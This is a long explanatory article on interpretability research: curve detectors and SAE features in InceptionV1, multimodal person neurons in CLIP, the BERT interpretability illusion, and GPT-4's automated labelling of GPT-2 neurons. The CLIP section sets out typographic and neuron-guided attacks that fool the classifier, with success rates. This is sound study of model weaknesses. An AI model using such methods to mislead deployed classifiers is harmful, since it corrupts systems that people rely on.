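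Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found no evidence that visualizations help people understand what causes a unit to fire any better than simpler alternatives. Cammarata and colleagues were more optimistic. Studying the curve family took them months instead of the week they had expected, but they said that they had understood the basics at first glance and that this is usually possible for other families. The curve neurons are weak evidence for that claim. Their quick label survived thorough testing, but they are only one family, and the researchers chose it partly because it would be easy to test.

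### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

Another way to test an explanation is to try building a working copy from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out from InceptionV1's weights how it detects curves, then built an artificial version.

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Early layers detect edges, which later layers combine into short, rough lines. These feed into neurons for cleaner lines and small curves, which layer 3b combines into its curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights for lines that follow the tangent of its preferred curve. For example, a neuron for an arc like the top of a circle has positive weights for rising lines on the left, level lines in the middle and falling lines on the right. If an image has all of these in the right places, their contributions add up to a large total. A single straight line matches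 only part of the pattern, which explains why the neurons respond weakly to edges.

Curve neurons also become more selective by 3b. Those in the third and fourth layers respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while those in 3b don't. One layer after 3b, the network starts to represent objects, and the label "curve detector" becomes harder to apply. Neuron 4a:406 in that layer looked like a curve detector with confusing extra responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles, and admitted that such choices are partly subjective.

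The full circuit has around 50,000 parameters, normally far too many to understand one by one. But much of it consists of rotated copies of the same pattern, so someone who understands how the network builds one curve detector also understands most of the other nine. The same is true of many of the line and edge neurons that feed into them. This reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

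One of the researchers built the artificial version by choosing the weights by hand, without looking at InceptionV1's. The team then showed drawn curves to both sets of neurons. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations, but they were less reliable across different colours and textures.

This is stronger evidence than a collection of examples. Any set of images covers only a tiny share of those a neuron could receive, and many different functions would give the same responses to them, whereas the weights determine the response to every possible image. Building a copy is also a stricter test than judging whether pictures look like curves, because the artificial neurons would probably not have worked if the explanation had left out an essential step.

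The comparison is limited because it used the same kind of drawings that had guided the explanation, and because two circuits could produce similar outputs in different ways. The copy's trouble with colours and textures also shows that the simple explanation omits part of what InceptionV1 does. The explanation accounts better for how the network detects a curve's shape than for how the network avoids responding to everything else.

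There is some evidence that other networks use the same method. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an example in a vision transformer, a type of image network with a very different design. Features for colour contrast combine into a line detector, line detectors combine into a curve detector, and lines and curves combine into a more complex feature for the upper half of a curve. This is one circuit in one model, but it is close to what *Curve Circuits* found. Progress on understanding InceptionV1 as a whole has been slower. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists an overall understanding of the network as future work.

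### The missing orientations

The family claim needed the most revision. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses of the ten neurons by orientation and found two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. They knew that the gaps were partly filled by "double curve" neurons in the same layer, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. But a neuron with two preferred orientations doesn't fit neatly into a family of detectors with one each.

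Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, suspected that some curve features were in superposition, stored across several neurons, so that a search through individual neurons would miss them. She trained SAEs on five early layers. In layer 3b, she used only the part where the curve detectors are concentrated and gave the SAE eight times as many features as neurons. She then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves.

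Some of the features closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to curves at orientations that none of the ten neurons covered. The network therefore represents most of the orientations missing from the list of neurons.

One double curve neuron also split into simpler parts. (It is number 359 in the paper's text but 349 in the figure caption.) It corresponded mainly to three SAE features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton thought the third might be an SAE error, so she trained two more SAEs with a higher penalty on feature strengths. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This suggests that the neuron is polysemantic and that the first SAE had not fully separated its two meanings.

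This evidence covers only one neuron and three SAEs, though, and Gorton describes the paper as a very early report that relies on examples. She thinks the examples reflect a general trend but does not try to show it systematically. The experiments test what makes the features fire, so they don't show whether later layers use the new curve features the way they use the neurons.

Gorton looked for such families automatically in a second paper, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). She trained a network similar to an SAE to take the activations for one image and predict the activations for 32 versions of it, at 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. This shows how each feature responds as the image rotates. The curve features returned to their starting point only after a full turn, as curve detectors should, because an arc turned upside down faces the opposite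 way. A line feature did so after half a turn, because a line turned upside down is the same line. The features also fell into families that largely matched those earlier researchers had assembled by hand.

If SAEs can keep finding curve detectors between the existing ones, there may be no correct number of them. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that the neurons and the SAE features are both slices of one continuous object. An ordinary SAE assigns each feature a single direction, but curve orientations form a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. An SAE can only cover the circle by using a separate feature for each short section.

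Fel and colleagues therefore trained a variant that switches groups of directions on and off together. A single group of 16 directions was active for curves at every orientation and represented all of them as one connected loop. To see how the group encodes orientation, they rotated a drawn curve through every angle $\theta$ and split the group's response $\mathbf{m}(\theta)$ into waves:

$$\mathbf{m}(\theta) \approx \mathbf{m}_0 + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \left(\mathbf{a}_\omega \cos \omega\theta + \mathbf{b}_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

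The wave with $\omega = 1$ repeats every full turn and accounted for 59% of the variation. The wave with $\omega = 2$ repeats every half turn and accounted for 18%, and the wave with $\omega = 3$ accounted for 12%. Fel and colleagues think the half-turn wave explains why some curve neurons also respond to curves facing the opposite way.

Any response can be split into waves like this, so they checked whether the extra ones could be noise. They gave the same group an artificial input containing only the $\omega = 1$ wave plus random noise with as much energy as the rest of the real signal. The waves at $\omega = 2$ and $\omega = 3$ then accounted for just 0.04% each, so noise is a very unlikely explanation. However, the result is also consistent with a set of separate neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations. These neurons would produce higher waves too, because a single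 wave that repeats once per turn can't form a narrow bump.

Fel and colleagues say that the large number of curve features is an artifact of SAEs and not a property of the network. That seems right for the SAE features, whose number depends partly on the size of the dictionary. It is less clearly right for Cammarata and colleagues' ten neurons, which are part of InceptionV1 however it is studied. The distinction matters little for knowing what 3b:379 responds to, but more for counting the concepts in a network. A larger SAE could probably divide the same circle of orientations into narrower ranges, and the feature for each range would look like another curve detector.

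## Person neurons in CLIP

A person is a much more abstract concept than a curve. In March 2021, several of the researchers who had studied InceptionV1's curve detectors reported neurons for individual people in CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model that combines a vision network with a text network. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption would produce similar outputs.

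In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) claimed that some neurons in CLIP's vision network respond to one person or fictional character in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. The vision network receives the name as a picture of letters, so the text network isn't involved. The claim still looks right when the neurons fire strongly. But they respond to more than a name like "Spider-Man neuron" suggests, and most of the people CLIP can recognise don't have their own neuron.

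### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of several sizes but focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4. Its vision network is a ResNet, which, like InceptionV1, applies each neuron at many positions in the image. They studied the last layer that works this way, which has roughly 2,560 neurons.

Neuron 244 fires for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and images of the word "spider". It also fires for real spiders, spider-themed icons, his alter ego Peter Parker, and other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Goh and colleagues compared it with a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

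Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron by looking at the examples that activated it most. The team's other main tools were feature visualization and a search for the English words that most activated each neuron when shown as images. All three methods show what activates a neuron most strongly. The team published hand-labelled studies of weaker firings for three other neurons but not for this one, so the share of its firings that relate to Spider-Man is unknown.

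It is also unclear whether spiders and Spider-Man count as one meaning or two. Goh and colleagues noticed that CLIP's polysemantic neurons often combine concepts with a superficial link. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. They suggested that the network might have been unable to distinguish such concepts early in training, though they did not rule out coincidence. The Spider-Man neuron could be a milder case of this, because the animal and the superhero share little besides a word and an emblem.

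### Strong and weak firings of the Trump neuron

The team tested its neuron for Donald Trump more thoroughly. They collected about 650 images from across the neuron's range of activations, and Cammarata sorted them into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He had used the same method for the curve neuron 3b:379. Over 90% of the images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

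That cutoff is very high. Activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, so values above 30 occur, but the team had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme bands. The label "related to Trump" also covers more than images showing Trump himself, because the neuron responds to caricatures and effigies of him and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

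The neuron also fires, more weakly, for people who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To measure this, the researchers searched Google Images for photographs of 11 public figures giving a speech at a microphone. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most, and its responses to the others roughly matched how closely people would associate them with him. This is some evidence of sensitivity, because the researchers did not choose the photographs by how strongly they activated the neuron. But the test was favourable, because they kept only photographs that showed the person's face clearly.

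Some images pushed the neuron well below zero, including pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The labelled set had only four images in the category for black and gay rights, so the researchers tested the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights". These reliably produced values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The pattern reflects associations that CLIP learned from the internet, but it probably matters little for the network's output, because the values were measured before the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero. After that step, the neuron gives the same output for a rainbow flag as for an irrelevant picture that also falls below zero.

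The 90% figure measures specificity only for the strongest firings. Weak firings are far more common, and Goh and colleagues acknowledged that their graphs do not show how often the neuron fails to fire when its concept is present.

Another of their case studies shows that weaker activations can matter a lot. They labelled more than 400 images for a neuron they described as an "East Africa" neuron. Flags, country names and other national symbols activated it most strongly. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top examples would have called it a neuron for countries and missed that it usually responds to people's appearance. The regional label is also doubtful, because the country name that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", which is in West Africa.

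### Most people have no neuron of their own

Goh and colleagues wrote that CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with combinations of neurons, not a dedicated neuron for each person. For example, the Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence, and that response helps to represent Pence. Which people get a neuron seems to depend partly on chance. Trump was the only person with one in every CLIP model the team examined, perhaps because OpenAI had collected the training data in 2019, during his presidency.

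OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers did not find a San Francisco neuron. The city also did not seem to break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the network stores this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

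The researchers also avoided the term "concept neurons", in case it encouraged people to read too much into the neurons, and preferred to think of them as topics. A neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama, and one for Hitler responds to loosely related things like German food. On this view, the person is only the strongest example of the neuron's topic. That seems a better description than "person neuron", and it explains why the Spider-Man neuron also responds to spiders.

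To estimate how many neurons in the layer make sense, the team examined a sample of 50. They judged 38 (76%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%) to be interpretable and nine (18%) to be polysemantic with understandable parts. They could not make sense of the other three (6%). The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in judging the neurons. The researchers made the judgements themselves, apparently from the same evidence of strong responses that they used elsewhere, and the "East Africa" neuron suggests that such evidence can make a neuron look simpler than it is. The 76% also includes neurons for colours, watermarks and anything else with a recognisable meaning, so it does not measure how common person neurons are.

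A more independent method is to have outsiders predict how a unit will respond to new images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports such an experiment on 767 randomly selected units from nine image models, including two versions of CLIP. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. Scaling up alone did not make a model's units easier to understand.

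### The comparison with the "Halle Berry" neuron

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the Spider-Man neuron bore "a remarkable resemblance" to a neuron in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) had reported recordings from eight epilepsy patients, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One patient's neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman but not for other pictures of Catwoman, which suggests that it was narrower than the Spider-Man neuron.

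Such responses were rare. The electrodes picked up 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from groups of neurons that the researchers could not separate. Of the 993 signals, 132 responded to at least one picture. Among those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing, and eight responded to both a person and that person's name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues later found a higher proportion in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026). They recorded 1,415 signals from 17 patients, of which 314 responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of those also responded to the written name.

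*The Value of Failure in Science* describes how popular science writing used the Halle Berry neuron to revive an old idea in neuroscience, the "grandmother cell", a single neuron that stands for one person and nothing else. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already rejected this idea in the original paper, for three reasons. Some of the neurons responded to more than one person. The recording sessions were short, so the researchers could test only a tiny share of the things a neuron might respond to. They also found matches more often than the idea would predict. If a patient knew 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responded to only one of them, a session with about 94 pictures would find a match for fewer than 1% of neurons, but 13% of the recorded signals responded to at least one picture.

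Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cite an estimate that each neuron in this part of the brain helps represent 50 to 150 people or objects, and that up to a million neurons help represent each person or object. They consider these numbers upper limits, partly because the researchers had chosen pictures that mattered to the patients.

When a human neuron responds to several things, they are often related. The famous Jennifer Aniston neuron is one of these cells. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a neuron that fired for both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not for other members of the cast. They argue that such neurons store associations from personal experience. Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed instead that some of these neurons respond to faces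 that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that many of the responses in that experiment could be false positives, because it showed each picture only once and used a weak test for what counted as a response.

CLIP's person neurons do resemble those recorded in patients, though in a slightly different way from the one reported in headlines. Neither kind of neuron seems to stand for just one person, and both respond to associated people. The evidence about CLIP is better in one respect, because researchers can show a network millions of images, while a patient sees about a hundred in a session.

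Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, looked for a similarity at a larger scale. Using brain scans of five people who had viewed 50 images, they checked whether the images that produced similar activity in the hippocampus also produced similar activations in various networks. As a group, models trained on more than one kind of data matched the hippocampus better than purely visual models did. This is only weak support for the comparison, because the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant on its own, and brain scans cannot detect individual neurons.

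### Fooling CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on a picture might make the network label the picture as that object. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. In one example, CLIP's most likely label for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the researchers added the word "pizza" in eight places, the most likely label was "pizza", at 83.7%.

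They measured how often the attacks worked on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. An attack succeeded if the target became the most likely class. They did not count photographs the model had already assigned to that class.

| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate | How the team found the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% | Looking at neurons |
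| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | Trying class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% | Looking at neurons |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% | Looking at neurons |

The piggy bank attack exploited a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. The neuron's label led to a correct and surprising prediction about the model's behaviour.

The attacks show that CLIP's classifications depend heavily on written words, but they don't show that any particular neuron is responsible, because adding the word "trash" to a picture can change the activations of many neurons at once. Attacks could also be found without studying neurons. A brute-force search through class names found "shark", which worked more often than two of the three attacks that came from neurons.

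Goh and colleagues tested causal effects more directly for emotions. They gave the network a blank image, raised the activation of one neuron and found that the image then matched the corresponding emotion word better. They did not report steering or ablating the Spider-Man or Trump neurons, so their causal effects remain untested.

Some ablation evidence comes from a different kind of model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text and later connected to an image network by other researchers. One of its neurons fires for pictures of horses and makes words like "horses" and "racing" more likely in the caption. For each image, the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the first noun in the caption. Ablating the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the model's neurons,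 lowered that noun's probability by 80% on average, while ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. A large drop is not surprising, because the researchers had selected the neurons for their effect on that noun, and ablating 6,400 neurons together doesn't show what a single neuron, such as the one for horses, contributes.

### What neurons contribute to the output in another version of CLIP

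Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, reached a less favorable conclusion about CLIP's neurons. They studied versions of CLIP whose vision network is a transformer, mainly ViT-B-32. The transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch, plus an extra list that becomes its summary of the whole image. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary.

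It is hard to measure what one neuron contributes to this summary. Its direct contribution is nearly the same for every image. Ablation doesn't reveal much either, because other neurons make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the part of a neuron's effect that passes through later attention heads and then straight to the output:

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} a_i^{l',h}(I)\; p_i(I)\; P\,W^{l',h}\,\mathbf{w}_n$$

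Here $p_i(I)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at patch $i$ of image $I$, and $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in a later layer $l'$ gives that patch. The neuron's output is its activation times the vector $\mathbf{w}_n$, which the matrices $W^{l',h}$ and $P$ map through the head to the model's output. Only $a$ and $p$ depend on the image. The researchers call the full expression the neuron's second-order effect.

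These second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10 of 12. When the researchers replaced the second-order effects of every neuron in layer 9 with their averages, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages lowered it only to 52.3%, because the later layers could partly compensate.

Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images in the ImageNet validation set. The neurons are therefore selective, but each could still have more than one meaning. The set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so 2% of it is 1,000 images, as many as in 20 whole classes.

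To find each neuron's meanings, Gandelsman and colleagues approximated its effect with a single direction in CLIP's output space, which barely changed the model's accuracy. CLIP's text network produces outputs in the same space, so they described the direction as a weighted sum of words or phrases. The words for one neuron in layer 9 included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed both cars and boats. The phrases for the same neuron mentioned pinstripe suits and a bullmastiff's neck folds.

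Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones. Their examples support this for some neurons, but they did not count how many. Their method also describes every neuron with a fixed number of phrases, so a list of several phrases alone is not evidence of several meanings. For example, one neuron's words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could all be about winter. However, the method needed 128 phrases per neuron to get close to the model's original accuracy, so a short label omits much of what these neurons contribute.

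The researchers then used the unrelated pairings to mislead the model. To make it mistake a ship for a truck, for example, they chose the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two apart and collected other words associated with those neurons. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes containing a ship and some of the things those words named, and an image generator drew them. The table shows how many images out of 100 fooled the model, averaged over three attempts. For the "similar words" column, the researchers chose words by their similarity to the two class names, without using neurons.

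| Correct class | Mistaken for | Words from relevant neurons | Similar words | Words from random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The neurons helped the attack. Their words did better than the alternatives in every case, although the gap for birds and frogs was within the variation between attempts. The model still classified most of the images correctly. Because the attack used 100 neurons together, it does not show that one neuron's double meaning can cause a mistake.

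None of this contradicts what Goh and colleagues claimed. Goh's team studied which images make a neuron fire, using neurons in a ResNet's last layer before the summary of the image. Gandelsman and colleagues studied what neurons inside the layers of a transformer add to the output, and did not look for person neurons. Goh's team had also found that nearly a fifth of the neurons in their sample were polysemantic. The later results are a reason not to assume that neurons throughout CLIP, or in every version of it, are as easy to label as the Spider-Man neuron.

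### Scoring neurons and features automatically

More recent work on CLIP has mostly tried to replace its neurons with SAE features and to score both automatically. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that the features are more monosemantic than the neurons. Its score is high if an image network judges the images that activate a unit to be similar. The researchers compared the score with people's preferences on 1,000 pairs of units and reported good agreement. But people seem to have judged each unit by its top 16 images, so the comparison provides little evidence about weaker activations.

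Such a score may also be a poor fit for multimodal neurons. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of a spider and the printed word "spider" do not look alike, and an image network trained without text would probably rate them as very different. The Spider-Man neuron could then get a low score because it responds to all three, which is the property that made it famous. If CLIP itself is used to measure similarity, the score could instead be too high, since CLIP may rate the three images as similar partly because they activate the same neurons.

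*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) studies the link between images and text more directly, by training SAEs on the outputs of both of CLIP's networks. SAEs that handle features in groups produced more features that were active for both images and captions than a standard SAE did, and those features had higher monosemanticity scores. But the experiment measured the similarity of each feature's inputs with a second CLIP model, which may share the first one's mistaken associations.

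## Labelled neurons in BERT and GPT-2

Researchers studied the curve and Spider-Man neurons one at a time, but two projects on language models worked much faster and named each neuron from a handful of texts. In 2021, a team at Google found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in the model BERT often changed from one dataset to another. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Other researchers tested some of the highest-scoring labels and found that they fitted only about half of the inputs that made the neurons fire.

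### One BERT neuron and three patterns

Programmers often use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to summarise a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked for neurons with clear meanings. They seemed to find many when they used only one dataset.

Their main example is neuron 221. They ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT and read the ones that activated the neuron most. These were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, however, the top examples began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top examples described characters taking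 things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each dataset suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels were unrelated.

To find out how common this was, the researchers added a fourth dataset of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences and looked at randomly chosen neurons. Annotators read ten sentences at a time and noted any pattern shared by at least three of the sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or a random selection. The researchers also included top examples for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights.

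| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top examples were real, in that random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent a concept. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that the researchers counted a neuron again for each dataset, so the average probably comes from far fewer than 25 neurons.

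BERT's summary numbers are also an unusual kind of neuron because no step like ReLU acts on each one separately. This may be why they were no more meaningful than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues informally checked two earlier layers and thought the same was true there, but no such step acts separately on those numbers either. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the neurons that OpenAI labelled in GPT-2, which do pass through such a step.

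### Why the pattern changed with the dataset

One reason is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's 768 numbers for it. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region of the space in each dataset.

Pooling the datasets would not always have settled which label was right. When the researchers compared datasets two at a time, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases. In the rest, every top example from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, so a researcher who pooled the two would have seen only the stronger pattern and might not have suspected another.

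This doesn't explain why each dataset shows a clear pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is *global*, moving in a certain direction from anywhere in the space leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is *dataset-level*, this works only in the region that one dataset occupies. If it is *local*, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them. With local concepts, the top examples for almost any direction could fall in some cluster and look alike, even though the direction has no meaning.

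To look for global and dataset-level concepts, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Five groups in random order would pass this test $2/5!$, or 1.7%, of the time. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT seems to have some global directions. But the words that passed most often were words such as "can", "is" and "are", which are nothing like the labels the annotators had written.

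The evidence for local concepts is less convincing. If a pattern comes from a cluster, a neuron's top examples should be about as similar to each other as they are to their nearest neighbours in the full space. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far these two sets of similarities overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not in either Wikipedia dataset alone. They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local clusters, but an overlap of 0.026 is very small, so clusters may be only part of the reason.

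Unusual sentences also contributed. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of top-ten places. The patterns still changed between datasets after the researchers removed these sentences. Some patterns were probably imaginary, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per set of sentences on average and another found 1.6.

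Feature visualization is one way to avoid depending on a dataset. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues tried this on 924 BERT neurons. Their optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best of BERT's roughly 30,000 vocabulary items produced 1.3. The optimised inputs also did not resemble words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, lower than the 0.15 between the unrelated words "sofa" and "unit". When the researchers optimised one input for 250 to 450 neurons together, it did come close to a word.

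Baeumel and colleagues seem to read too much into the 3% figure when they take it as a sign that words miss most of what a neuron encodes. Their optimised inputs are blends of many words that BERT would never receive in practice, so a neuron's response to them may be a poor guide to how it responds to real inputs. They also tested only single words, so a neuron that responds to phrases would look meaningless. The finding that no single word matches a neuron is more useful, and it fits with BERT spreading each word over many neurons.

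### Neurons tied to one next word

Some neurons may be less vulnerable to this problem. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons", which make one particular token more likely to come next. An earlier example comes from *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), which describes a neuron for predicting the word "an". Neo and colleagues found such neurons by comparing a neuron's output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ with the vector $\mathbf{e}^t$ that represents each token $t$:

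$$s = \max_t \; \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{e}^t$$

A neuron with a high score $s$ pushes the model towards the token that gives the maximum. The label comes from the model's weights, so it can't change with the dataset, which is a strong advantage. Neo and colleagues also chose their top examples from the Pile, a collection of text that includes books, computer code and academic papers. Each set of examples they checked came from at least two parts of the Pile, and most came from four or more. They say only that their approach "may avoid" the illusion, because they looked at just the strong activations and did not repeat the analysis on separate datasets.

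The label also describes only the neuron's effect on the output, and a neuron can fire for several reasons. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the word "number". One attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) activates it in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another in phrases like "passport number". A researcher who labelled this neuron by its inputs could reach different labels from music journalism and from official forms. These neurons are also exceptional, since Neo and colleagues took only the 40 highest-scoring ones from each of the last five layers.

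### How GPT-4 labelled and scored GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI released its labels for GPT-2 XL in May 2023. The aim was to automate work that people had been doing by hand, which would be hopelessly slow for larger models. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* gives the example of a neuron that fires "when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
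2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 receives the label and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predictions $s_i$ with the real activations $a_i$ by calculating their correlation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

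Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship. This is the automated interpretability score, which researchers now also use for SAE features.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of text, because most neurons fire rarely and a small random sample may contain no firings to predict. According to Bau Lab, OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mix of top-activating examples and random texts.

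OpenAI also proposed a score based on the model's output. It replaces the neuron's activations with GPT-4's predictions and measures how much the output changes:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output when using the predictions}}{\text{change in output when using the neuron's average}}$$

The score is 1 if the predictions are as good as the real activations, so that the output doesn't change, and 0 if they are no better than fixing the neuron at its average. Calculating this score takes a lot of computing power, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

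OpenAI said "the vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. It reported more than 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger models. In layer 10, scores averaged 0.147 on the mixture of top and random texts.

OpenAI's researchers described most of the high-scoring neurons as "not very interesting", so the ones they picked out were not typical. The project's OpenAI credits name the people who found neurons for similes, a "pattern break" neuron and a "don't stop" neuron. A researcher found the simile neurons by comparing neurons with a simple table of their average activation on each token. Such a table works well for neurons that respond to particular words, so a poor match can point to neurons that depend on context. OpenAI also found many interesting neurons that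 GPT-4 had failed to explain well.

### Testing the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested the labels of 300 neurons chosen at random from those with scores of at least 0.8. To measure sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted a neuron's label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure specificity, they searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the label. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed mistaken or ambiguous ones.

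The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the examples they fired on fitted the labels. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, did somewhat better: their neurons fired on 78% of the fitting examples, compared with 62% for other labels. Labels paired with random neurons had almost no predictive value.

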